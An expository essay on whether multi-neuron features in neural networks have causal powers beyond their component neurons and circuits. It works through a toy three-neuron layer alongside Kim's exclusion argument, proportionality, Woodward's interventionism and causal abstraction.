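# Whether features spanning many neurons have causal powers beyond their component circuits

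## What features and circuits are, and what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Its explanations rarely describe each neuron separately. A researcher might say that a language model has a feature for negative sentiment, or for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that this feature makes the model more likely to output certain words. Such a feature is usually a pattern across many neurons, each of which computes its own output whether or not anybody has named the pattern. This raises the question of whether the feature itself has a causal effect on the model's output, or whether the neurons alone cause it and the feature is just a convenient way to describe what they do.

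The answer depends on what a feature is and on what counts as its parts, and the literature is loose about both.

### How one layer computes the next

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron, and computes them from the previous layer's activations. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If p is the list of activations from the previous layer, a layer with ReLU computes its own activations as h = ReLU(Wp + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. Training sets W and b, which then stay fixed while the network runs.

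Take a made-up layer of three neurons that reads three units below it. The lower units detect a harsh word ("awful"), a negated compliment ("not good") and a cooking term. All biases are zero, and the weights are:

- neuron 1: 3, 2, 3
- neuron 2: −1, 4, −2
- neuron 3: −2, 1, 3

A review with a harsh word and nothing else sets the lower units to (1, 0, 0). The three totals are 3, −1 and −2, and ReLU turns them into h = (3, 0, 0). A review with a negated compliment gives h = (2, 4, 1), and a recipe gives h = (3, 0, 3).

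Neuron 1 has the same activation, 3, for the harsh review and for the recipe. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if, like this one, it responds strongly to unrelated inputs. Now take a weighted sum of all three activations, f = w·h = 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, where w is the fixed vector (2, 1, −2). The sum is 6 for the harsh review, 6 for the negated compliment and 0 for the recipe. It gives the two negative reviews the same value, which no single neuron does. The vector w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and f measures how far h extends along it. In this sense a feature is a direction. The two negative reviews' activation patterns, (3, 0, 0) and (2, 4, 1), are two realisations of the same feature value.

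The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour, and the network needs a negative bias and a ReLU to filter that out. The benefit of storing more features outweighs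 the interference when features are rare, because rare features are seldom active at the same time.

Whether large language models do the same is less certain than the popularity of the idea suggests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear although the features do not outnumber the neurons. (The made-up layer above is a case of this: three properties, three neurons, and neuron 1 is polysemantic anyway.)

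### What researchers call a feature

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things that interpretability papers call a feature: a single neuron, a linear direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. The choice matters here because a feature relates to its parts differently under each definition.

If a feature is a neuron, the question hardly arises, because the feature is the same thing as its carrier and the network's architecture supplies it. But neurons make poor features. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot on an image model in which an automated judge found 28 of 100 random neurons interpretable, compared with 74 of 100 dictionary features.

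The question arises when a feature is a direction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the coefficients in a weighted sum like 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ are not part of the original network. Researchers have to find them, usually by training a classifier on the activations, so a sceptic can say that w is the researcher's invention. The sceptic may be right, but a neuron in the next layer also takes a weighted sum of h, and if its weights match w, the direction is in the network.

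ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so in a layer with a ReLU the individual neurons are real computational units. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its output. Nothing in the residual stream acts on one coordinate at a time. As Elhage and colleagues explain for representations of this kind, one could scramble the coordinates, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. So the statement that a feature spreads over many neurons is partly about the choice of axes when the feature is in the residual stream, but not when it is in a ReLU layer.

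Dictionary elements come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to approximate activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE computes a strength for every direction from the activations h, z = ReLU(Eh + c), and reconstructs the activations as ĥ = Dz. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a multiple of the summed strengths, and this second term pushes most strengths to zero. Each SAE feature therefore has two vectors, a row of E used to compute its strength and a column of D that its strength multiplies in the reconstruction.

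SAEs made it possible to list millions of candidate features without naming them in advance. But Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half the features come back. SAEs also rebuild activations imperfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that put a 16-million-element dictionary into GPT-4, after which the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary's features therefore leave out a fair amount of what the activations do.

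Features that change with the random seed may still do something in the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers too readily assume a single true decomposition of a network, when biology works with several at once. Unstable dictionaries are good evidence against a single true decomposition, but much weaker evidence that a given direction fails to predict what the network will do.

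A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together compute something. Its nodes can be attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text), whole blocks, or features. A feature that is a node in a circuit is defined partly by its connections to the nodes before and after it.

Definitions also differ on whether a feature must have a causal role. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation is both predictive of a concept and "causally relevant" to its expression. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires that a representation carry the information and that removing it would hurt the model's performance. Definitions like these rule out features that do nothing, so they partly settle the question in advance. Joshi and colleagues define a feature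 simply as a subspace and leave it to experiment whether it means or does anything. Their definition is better for this report because it allows a sceptic to claim that a feature does nothing.

Williams and colleagues note that "feature" sometimes refers to something inside the model (a neuron, a direction) and sometimes to what that thing represents (positive sentiment, a curve in an image). Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A feature may represent the Golden Gate Bridge, but the bridge itself does not change the model's activations. The vehicle is therefore the candidate cause, and the question is whether grouping vehicles by their content, or by their value of f, helps predict what happens next.

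### Carriers and upstream circuits

People who ask whether features have powers beyond their "component circuits" tend to confuse what a feature is composed of with what causes it. In the hypothetical layer, the three neurons compose the feature and are called its carriers, because f is 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. The three lower units and the nine weights above them form the upstream circuit, which causes the feature's value.

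In a transformer the difference shows up as two ways of breaking down the same number. For a direction w in the residual stream, and setting aside the rescaling steps between blocks,

f = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

f = w·(input embedding) + w·(output of block 1) + w·(output of block 2) + …

The top line covers the carriers at one moment, while the bottom line covers the outputs of every earlier computation in the network that wrote to the stream.

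*Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems in general, illustrates the same distinction with a clock. Gears, motors and hands constitute the clock rather than produce it, and when the whole changes, its parts change at the same instant. Interventions (setting an activation to a chosen value during a run and letting the rest of the network compute) make the distinction easy to test. An experimenter can change the feature without changing the upstream circuit, by letting the circuit run as usual and then overwriting h, but cannot change f without changing h. For example, when h = (3, 0, 0), f is 6, and making it 7 requires changing at least one neuron's activation.

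SAEs address only one of these relations. Sharkey and colleagues criticize such methods for describing activations but not the mechanisms in the weights that compute them. A researcher who finds a feature in an SAE's dictionary learns which neurons carry it but very little about the circuit that computes it.

A feature can have effects of its own even though an upstream circuit caused it, just as a falling domino can knock over the next one after being knocked over itself. It is harder to say whether the feature has causal powers beyond those of its carriers, the neurons it spans, because they are active at the same time as the feature and have every effect it has.

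### Three claims about what features do

The added-effects claim, that features have effects their parts do not determine, is the strongest claim one could make for features, and it is false for an ordinary run of a network. Each layer's activations are a function of the activations before it, so the output is y = F(h), where h is the activations at a given layer and F is the composition of the later layers with their fixed weights. The feature f is also a function of h. For f to add an effect, two runs with the same weights and the same h would need to have different outputs, which is impossible if y = F(h). (In a transformer, h has to include the activations at every position in the text, and if the program picks the next word at random, the random draw adds a difference that does not come from the feature.) Changing the feature by hand does not add an effect either, because it means changing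 h, and the new h determines the output just as the old one did.

Neurons can produce together what none produces alone, which is weaker than having added effects but easily mistaken for it. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 4). For the negated compliment, h = (2, 4, 1), it outputs 2. If we keep any one of the three neurons and set the other two to zero, it outputs 0. The joint effect therefore exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but the three activations and the weights still fix the output completely.

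So a feature's effects are just the effects of the activations that make it up. The exclusion argument in philosophy is about whether a feature can still count as a cause if its effects all come from its parts. The remaining dispute is whether citing the feature adds anything to an explanation.

According to the generalisation claim, features spanning many neurons do have causal powers beyond their component circuits. Statements about a feature's value hold on new inputs and when different neurons carry the feature, so someone who knows the value can predict what follows without knowing which neurons carried it. If no further information about those neurons would improve the prediction, the feature screens them off. Causal abstraction is a formal theory that is meant to specify when a high-level model built from such variables is true of a network.

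The label claim is that a feature is only a name researchers attach to a collection of activation patterns. Each pattern has its own effects, and the name doesn't help predict anything beyond the cases that suggested it. Joshi and colleagues ask a related question about a supposed "deception feature", which is whether it is something the model represents or a useful fiction. Their contrast is slightly different, because a fiction that reliably predicted the results of new interventions would do more than the label claim allows.

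The made-up layer shows how one of the two claims can hold without the other. Two units take the layer's activations as input. The matched unit has weights equal to w and a bias of −4, and the mismatched unit computes ReLU(2h₁ − h₃).

| Text | h | f | Matched unit | Mismatched unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh word | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Negated compliment | (2, 4, 1) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Recipe | (3, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

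The matched unit's output depends only on f. Any pattern with f = 6 gives an output of 2, including patterns the layer has never produced. The mismatched unit's output can't be predicted from f alone. The two negative reviews have the same value of f but get different outputs, while the negated compliment and the recipe have different values of f but get the same output. The two cases have the same layer, direction and feature values and differ only in the downstream weights, so examining the feature's own layer can't distinguish them.

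Intervening on the feature could also mislead here. Adding the vector w to the recipe's activations changes h to (5, 1, 1), raises f from 0 to 9, and raises the mismatched unit from 3 to 9. An experimenter would see the feature and the output rise together. The effect is real and inherited, but it doesn't show that the value of f determines the output across realisations.

A unit that takes a weighted sum of h responds to f alone, whatever the pattern, only if its weights are a multiple of w. A real network has thousands of units that take the same activations as input, and exact matches are presumably rare. The generalisation claim therefore holds to varying degrees, depending on which realisations actually occur. If the made-up network had only ever processed harsh reviews and recipes, f would have predicted even the mismatched unit perfectly, 6 for 6 and 3 for 0, but the negated compliment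 breaks the rule. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly grades claims about features on a six-level scale and reserves the top level for an account that predicts counterfactuals "it was not fitted to". Accounts that show only that intervening on the feature changes behaviour rank lower.

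## Philosophical arguments for and against higher-level causes

Philosophers debated higher-level causes in minds long before the question arose for neural networks. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental states depend entirely on brain states, that they are not identical to brain states because different brain states can realise the same mental one, and that they cause behaviour. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the first two claims rule out the third. His argument applies to features with almost no changes, and one of its premises is easier to defend for a network than for a brain.

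### Kim's exclusion argument

Take the made-up layer again, with its feature f = 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and let y be the network's output. The argument then runs:

1. The feature is distinct from the activation pattern that carries it. Having f = 6 is not the same as having h = (3, 0, 0), because (2, 4, 1) also gives 6.
2. The pattern fixes the feature, so f cannot change unless h does. Philosophers say that f supervenes on h.
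3. Given the weights, the pattern is causally sufficient for the output.
4. Outputs do not have two sufficient causes every time the network runs.
5. Therefore the feature does not cause the output.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the principle behind the argument: if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. Kim and many of his critics assume that thinking about the concept of causation can settle whether this principle is true.

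The claim that the lower level suffices is an assumption about physics in the case of a brain, usually called the causal closure of the physical, but in a network anyone with the weights can check it by arithmetic, since y = F(h). A defender of features therefore can't rely on the lower-level account being incomplete.

The claim about double causation is less secure. Two marksmen who hit the same target at the same moment both cause its fall, but such cases are rare, and each bullet travels its own path, whereas a feature and its carriers share one. Kim concludes that a higher-level cause would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains" (quoted in Baumgartner's *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*), and he finds its contribution mysterious. Kim also called the understanding of causation behind his argument perfectly intuitive, but *Experiments on Causal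 Exclusion* reports three experiments in which laypeople mostly didn't share it. They counted both a property and its realisers as causes, and the resulting overdetermination didn't bother them. Laypeople can be wrong about causation, but Kim can't use their intuitions to support his argument.

The exclusion argument can also be applied to the level below neurons. A chip stores the activation h₁ = 3 as a pattern of voltages, and many slightly different patterns would store the same number. The voltages are also sufficient for the output. If Kim's reasoning shows that the feature has no effects, it shows the same for neurons and for the circuits that some interpretability researchers prefer to discuss. The argument may still be sound, but it gives no reason to prefer circuits to features.

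### Whether the feature competes with its carriers

The simplest reply is that the feature is not separate from the activations. On any given run, f = 6 is a fact about three activations, as a total of £30 is a fact about the prices on a bill. The total and the prices are not competing causes of the customer's spending. Kim himself accepted what he called the causal inheritance principle, which List and Menzies report as the claim that a supervening property's causal powers are identical with, or at least determined by, those of the underlying property.

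This reply has a literal basis in some networks. The matched unit's weights equal w, so its weighted sum before the bias and ReLU is f, and the network itself computes the feature's value. With the mismatched unit, which computes ReLU(2h₁ − h₃), no downstream step equals f, and the feature exists only in the sense that somebody could calculate it.

The reply avoids Kim's argument by giving up the claim that the feature has powers beyond those of its carriers. This loses little, because y = F(h) had already ruled such powers out. But the reply leaves open whether the feature is worth mentioning. The value 6 is identical to one pattern on this run and to another on the next, and these separate identities don't establish whether the two patterns should be grouped together.

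### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper *Mental Causation* bears directly on that grouping. It introduced the idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring it about and no irrelevant detail. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo thinks the target's redness is the cause, because scarlet has too much detail. Someone who hears that the scarlet caused the pecking might expect the pigeon to ignore a crimson target. The exclusion principle implies instead that the redness did nothing, because scarlet is sufficient for the pecking and redness supervenes on scarlet.

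List and Menzies turn this into a test with two conditions. F makes a difference to G if every relevantly similar situation with F also has G, and every relevantly similar situation without F lacks G. In their example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures anyone who takes at least 150 mg. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg does not cure. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it is the property of the dose that made the difference to the recovery.

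The matched unit behaves like the patient. It is active (its output is above zero) whenever f is greater than 4. A harsh review sets h to (3, 0, 0) and f to 6, which activates the unit. The pattern (3, 0, 0) is not a difference-maker because (2, 4, 1) would also have activated the unit. The exact value f = 6 is not one either, because f = 7 would have had the same effect. The feature being above 4 meets both conditions. If the effect is instead that the unit outputs exactly 2, then f = 6 is the right cause, so how precisely the cause should be specified depends on the effect.

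List and Menzies draw a stronger conclusion than Yablo does. They call a higher-level causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred in some of the closest situations where the higher-level property had a different realiser. When a higher-level property is a difference-maker and the relation is realisation-insensitive, its actual realiser is not a difference-maker, and so on their account not a cause. In this case, which they call downwards exclusion, the feature excludes its carriers as causes, the reverse of Kim's argument. Exclusion can also run upwards. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the cause and redness would not. If every small change in the realiser would abolish the effect, both levels can be causes. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and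 that we have to examine a system to find out which.

List and Menzies's main example is close to a feature in a network. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys, an area that encodes plans to reach for a target. From the firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing yield the same rates, so List and Menzies treat the intention as the difference-maker and the particular firing pattern as too specific. The recordings show only that averaged rates carry information about the coming movement. Showing that the remaining detail makes no difference would require varying it while keeping the rates the same.

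In the case of the mismatched unit, the researcher has named the wrong variable. The unit outputs 6 for the harsh review, and the variable that makes the difference is g = 2h₁ − h₃, which is another direction in the same layer. The feature value f = 6 doesn't make the difference, because the negated compliment has the same value and gets an output of 3. Nor does the pattern (3, 0, 0), because (4, 0, 2) also gives an output of 6. When a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, the proportional cause is always some weighted sum of the carriers, because the unit takes nothing else from them. Proportionality therefore gives good reason to think that higher-level causes exist in networks, but no reason to think that a given feature from a researcher's list is one of them.

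Kim's answer was that by causation he meant production, in which one state generates another. He thought this was a stronger relation than the counterfactual dependence that Yablo, List and Menzies describe. Production is easy to describe in a network, where each neuron that carries the feature sends its activation multiplied by a weight, and the feature sends nothing of its own. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account he relied on, explains what production is. If it only means that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, too many things count as causes. For example, a man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't the reason. They're right that production needs explaining. Still, a reader who finds it the more natural notion can keep it and say that only neurons cause outputs, and will make the same predictions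 as everyone else about what the network does next.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises another problem for proportionality, which favors the cause that leaves out all irrelevant detail. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when somebody tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. Then "a red target or a tickle or stimulation" fits the pecking better than red does, but it is a terrible explanation. The problem is worse in a network, where we can let V be true whenever h is one of the patterns that the later layers will turn into the word "awful". V is perfectly proportional to the model's output of "awful", but it doesn't explain that output at all.

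Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, answers that the long disjunction combines variables that should be kept separate. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without showing it a red target, or blindfold it, which blocks the effect of colour but not of tickling. A causal model with one combined variable can't represent these differences. The same holds for V if a model outputs "awful" either because of a sentiment feature or because it is copying the word from earlier in the text, since a researcher could set or block each of these separately. Woodward's answer works well for cases like these, but the same objection may also apply to f, because it combines three neurons that an experimenter can set one by one.

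### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward is a philosopher of science and the main developer of interventionism, the theory that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. His justification for lumping is that, once the value of the lumped variable is given, the detail inside it can stop mattering. He calls this conditional irrelevance. In Woodward's definition, lower-level variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on a higher-level variable, if three things hold:

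- some intervention on the higher-level variable changes the effect
- some intervention on the lower-level variables changes the effect
- once the higher-level variable has a given value, no intervention on the lower-level variables that leaves this value alone changes the effect

This is the screening off that the generalisation claim about features depends on, stated for interventions rather than correlations. For a direction w, adding a vector d to the activations leaves f unchanged if w·d = 0. The vector d = (−1, 4, 1) meets this condition, because −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, and it changes the harsh review's pattern (3, 0, 0) to the negated compliment's (2, 4, 1). The matched unit's output stays the same but the mismatched unit's output changes, so the carriers remain relevant to the mismatched unit even when f is given.

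Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realisability, which requires only that different patterns can give the same value. Every variation that preserves the value must also leave the effect unchanged. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, fixing f still leaves 4,095 independent directions in which the activations can move, and strictly speaking none of them may make a difference. Woodward admits that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. He says that even his textbook case, in which a gas's temperature and pressure predict its behaviour whatever its individual molecules are doing, is almost but not quite true. There may also be systems in which no manageable higher-level variable screens off the detail, so no higher-level explanation is available. Testing whether trained networks are like this requires experiments that vary the activations while holding the feature's value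 fixed.

The answer also depends on the effect and on what else stays in place. Suppose a researcher cuts the connection from neuron 3 to the matched unit, which then computes ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 4). The harsh review still gives 2, but the negated compliment now gives 4, although f is 6 for both. So f screens off its carriers only while the connections are intact. Woodward can therefore accept f and still reject the pigeon's disjunction. Grouping activation patterns by their value of f is harmless for studying how the unit responds to different texts, but it can mislead someone who plans to remove parts of the network.

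Woodward claims less for the higher level than List and Menzies do. He argues only that the feature is no worse an explanation than the full pattern of activations, so researchers may use it. In the pigeon example, a fine-grained colour variable, together with a rule that lists which shades lead to pecking, explains the behaviour just as well as "red" does. He also rejects downwards exclusion. On his minimal condition for causation, scarlet did cause the pecking, since replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have prevented it. Citing scarlet merely leaves out what would happen with other reds. This view fits interpretability much better than downwards exclusion does. Setting the three carriers to zero switches the matched unit off, so it would be strange to deny that those neurons were among the causes.

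Part of Woodward's case is weaker for neural networks than for his own examples. He insists that an explanation must show how the effect depends on its causes, and that knowing a derivation exists in principle isn't enough. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. Economists can't derive share prices from particle physics. But anyone with a network's weights can run it, change an activation and run it again. The lower-level theory is complete, and using it to answer a single question takes little compute. Defenders of features as causes therefore can't argue that the lower level is out of reach. They have to show conditional irrelevance, meaning that once a feature's value is fixed, further differences among the neurons don't change the effect.

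### Changing a feature means changing its carriers

All of this assumes that one can intervene on a feature, and Baumgartner argues that by Woodward's own definitions one can't. In his 2003 book, Woodward defined X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if a possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and must be statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path that doesn't go through X.

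The variables f, h and y are in one set. The carriers h cause y by a path that doesn't run through f, because f is not an intermediate effect of h. Every manipulation that changes f changes h at the same moment, so it is correlated with another cause of y and doesn't count as an intervention on f. No one can hold h fixed while changing f from 6 to 7. Since no intervention on f with respect to y is possible, f does not cause y.

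This argument assumes less than Kim's. Baumgartner assumes only that the carriers are among the causes of the output, not that they are sufficient for it, and he doesn't assume that double causation is rare. Interventionism can handle ordinary cases of double causation. If neuron A makes B and C fire, and either of them is enough to make D fire, an experimenter can hold C fixed and vary B. But f and h can't be varied independently, because one is a function of the other.

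Writers on AI also use this definition. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner introduce interventionism with the condition that all other variables in the system are held fixed. If this condition were applied literally to a set containing both neurons and features, every claim about a feature's effects would be false, including claims by the researchers whose methods Millière and Buckner recommend.

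In a 2008 paper that addresses Kim's argument but not this one, Woodward treated causal claims as ill-defined when the interventions they require are impossible. Baumgartner points out that this doesn't help, because it makes "the feature causes the output" meaningless instead of false. Woodward's later papers give a better answer. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its realisers unchanged, and notes that within an interventionist framework this demand would by itself make all higher-level variables causally inert.

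Experimenters hold things fixed to rule out confounders. If a researcher changes a sentiment feature and accidentally changes the topic of the text as well, a change in the output might come from the topic. The carriers aren't a confounder in this sense, because changing them is how the researcher changes the feature. Asking what the feature does while the carriers are held fixed is like asking what a higher total on a bill would do if all the prices stayed the same. Woodward does change his definition to get the result he wants, and Baumgartner is right that the original excluded it. But the original was made for variables that can vary independently, and there's little reason to keep it for variables that can't.

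The dispute continues. Alexander Gebharter has argued that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, the mathematics interventionism relies on, vindicates Kim. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) addresses that argument. In *Mental causation, interventionism, probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still count the exclusion argument among the most prominent threats to mental causation.

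Woodward's answer creates a practical problem. If an intervention on f may change the carriers in any way that gives f the chosen value, then "set f to 9" can describe several different interventions. For the recipe, h = (3, 0, 3) and f = 0. Adding w gives (5, 1, 1), and raising neuron 2 alone gives (3, 9, 3). Both set f to 9. The matched unit outputs 5 either way, but the mismatched unit outputs 9 in one case and 3, its original value, in the other. Whether f causes the mismatched unit's output depends on which of two definitions Woodward considers is used. On the weaker one, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X from one value to another changes Y, so f causes the output. The stronger one requires a pair of values of X for which all such interventions change Y in the same way, so f does not cause it. Woodward thinks neither definition is more correct, although he mostly uses the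 weaker. For features the stronger one is more informative, because an experimenter who only changes h along w will never notice that other ways of setting f to the same value can have different effects.

People sometimes describe such experiments as top-down causation, in which the feature acts on its neurons. Carl Craver and William Bechtel, in *Top-Down Causation Without Top-Down Causes* (2007), argue that causes and effects always lie at the same level, and that apparent causation between levels combines ordinary causation with constitution, the relation between a whole and what makes it up. If a sentiment feature in one layer "makes" a neuron in the next layer fire, the carriers constitute the feature and cause the neuron to fire. Steering works the same way. Adding w to the activations changes the carriers, and that change constitutes the change in the feature, which does not then act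 back on the carriers. This account explains apparent top-down causation without supposing that a feature exerts an extra force on its parts. It leaves open whether f screens off its carriers.

### The dispute in writing on AI

Writers on AI mostly debate higher-level causes using the term "emergence", which machine learning researchers tend to apply to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for a stricter use, in which claiming emergence in a language model requires identifying coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour while "screening off details of lower level mechanisms such as weights and activations". By this standard, sudden jumps on a benchmark are neither sufficient nor necessary for emergence. Their guiding example is fluid dynamics, which predicts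 flow from bulk quantities such as pressure without following individual molecules.

This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance. It is a version of the generalisation claim and does not suggest that emergent properties have effects beyond those of their parts. The mention of weights makes it harder to interpret, because a feature can screen off activations only given the weights that come after it, as cutting the connection from neuron 3 showed. Perhaps the sensible reading is that someone who knows the coarse-grained variables can predict the model's behaviour without consulting the weights, as long as the weights stay fixed.

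Krakauer and colleagues sort claims of emergence in language models into sudden improvements with scale, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world. They judge the evidence incomplete for all three. They find the claims about world models most provocative, and their example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like the kind of compressed variable they ask for. But they cite another study that found the supposed board model was a large "bag of heuristics", and they consider the evidence weak that the representation causes the network's legal moves. They are readier to accept a result from an image network. In work in preparation, Guth and Ménard found that the statistics of the learned weights changed qualitatively at a particular point in the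 network's error curve, and that this change coincided with an improvement on the task.

They also raise a complication that applies to any trained system. Engineers build devices to ignore irrelevant microscopic detail, so nearly every engineered system has higher-level variables that screen off some of that detail, yet few people call a calculator emergent. Krakauer and colleagues respond by asking for an account of both the coarse-grained property and the local mechanism that produces it, and they do not accept good external behaviour as sufficient. Other researchers have tried to replace such judgements with numerical measures of emergence.

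In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should stop trying to explain models from neurons and circuits upwards. They note that meteorologists don't trace individual molecules and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons. They recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit and reads or changes them directly. As evidence against the bottom-up approach, they cite DeepMind researchers who spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components those researchers found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

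Part of this case is practical. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce them to a paragraph that a person could hold in mind. That may well be true, but it would be a reason to work at a higher level even if features screened off nothing. Their observation that models often keep much of the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers does bear on causation, since it suggests that some lower-level detail is irrelevant to some behaviour. But it doesn't identify the variable on which the behaviour depends. The behaviour could persist after a layer is removed because other components do the same job, without involving any feature that researchers have described.

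Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument against circuits also counts against features. They say that compressing a model loses the edge cases, and that much of the danger lies in those cases. But a single direction, such as one for honesty, is an extreme compression. If the omitted detail matters on rare inputs, a representation engineer who watches only that direction will miss them too, possibly without the warning that a messy circuit would give.

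Defenders of the bottom-up approach can answer that finding a pattern across many neurons only begins an explanation. Millière and Buckner, who make a general case for mechanistic explanation and were not replying to Hendrycks and Hiscott, concede that the lowest level is no explanation by itself, since one could write a language model as a single huge function without understanding why it behaves as it does. But they hold that an explanation should identify the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, because this shows where to intervene to change the result. They also warn against reading too much into decodable information. If somebody throws block letters into a pond, the right instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Likewise, a direction from which sentiment can be decoded represents sentiment only if the rest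 of the network uses it.

The warning applies to how representation engineers interpret a successful intervention, since pushing along w also moves the mismatched unit. It doesn't refute them, because they do intervene. Without deciding whether Kim was right, a researcher could tell the two units apart by reading their weights, which is bottom-up work, or by comparing different patterns with the same value of f.

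## Causal abstraction: when a feature-level model is true of a network

To tell the matched unit from the mismatched one, a researcher has to compare activation patterns that share a value of f. Causal abstraction turns that comparison into a definition. It takes two causal models, one with neurons as variables and one with features, and specifies when the feature model is a correct simplification of the neuron model. Scientists have applied the idea to weather patterns, brains and batteries as well as neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the full mathematics for networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the idea to explain what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm, and its small worked example makes the theory easy to check by hand.

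### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a rule for each variable, called a mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the mechanisms until every variable has a value. A network with fixed weights is already a causal model, with one variable per neuron.

The example uses a task that psychologists give to children and animals to test abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, where alike means that both pairs contain two identical objects or both contain two different ones. The obvious way to do this is to check the first pair, check the second pair and compare the answers. As a causal model, with every variable equal to 0 or 1, it looks like this:

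- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

XNOR is a logic gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. So B₁ = 1 means that the two inputs in the first pair are equal, and C = 1 means that either both pairs are equal or neither is. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this circuit M. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₁ to 0 on this input, B₁ no longer depends on A₁ and A₂, and C becomes XNOR(0, 0) = 1. Overwriting an activation in a network is a hard intervention too.

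### Exact transformation

Call the neuron-level model L and the feature-level model H. Comparing them takes two translations. One, τ, turns a state of L (the values of all its variables) into a state of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every low-level intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

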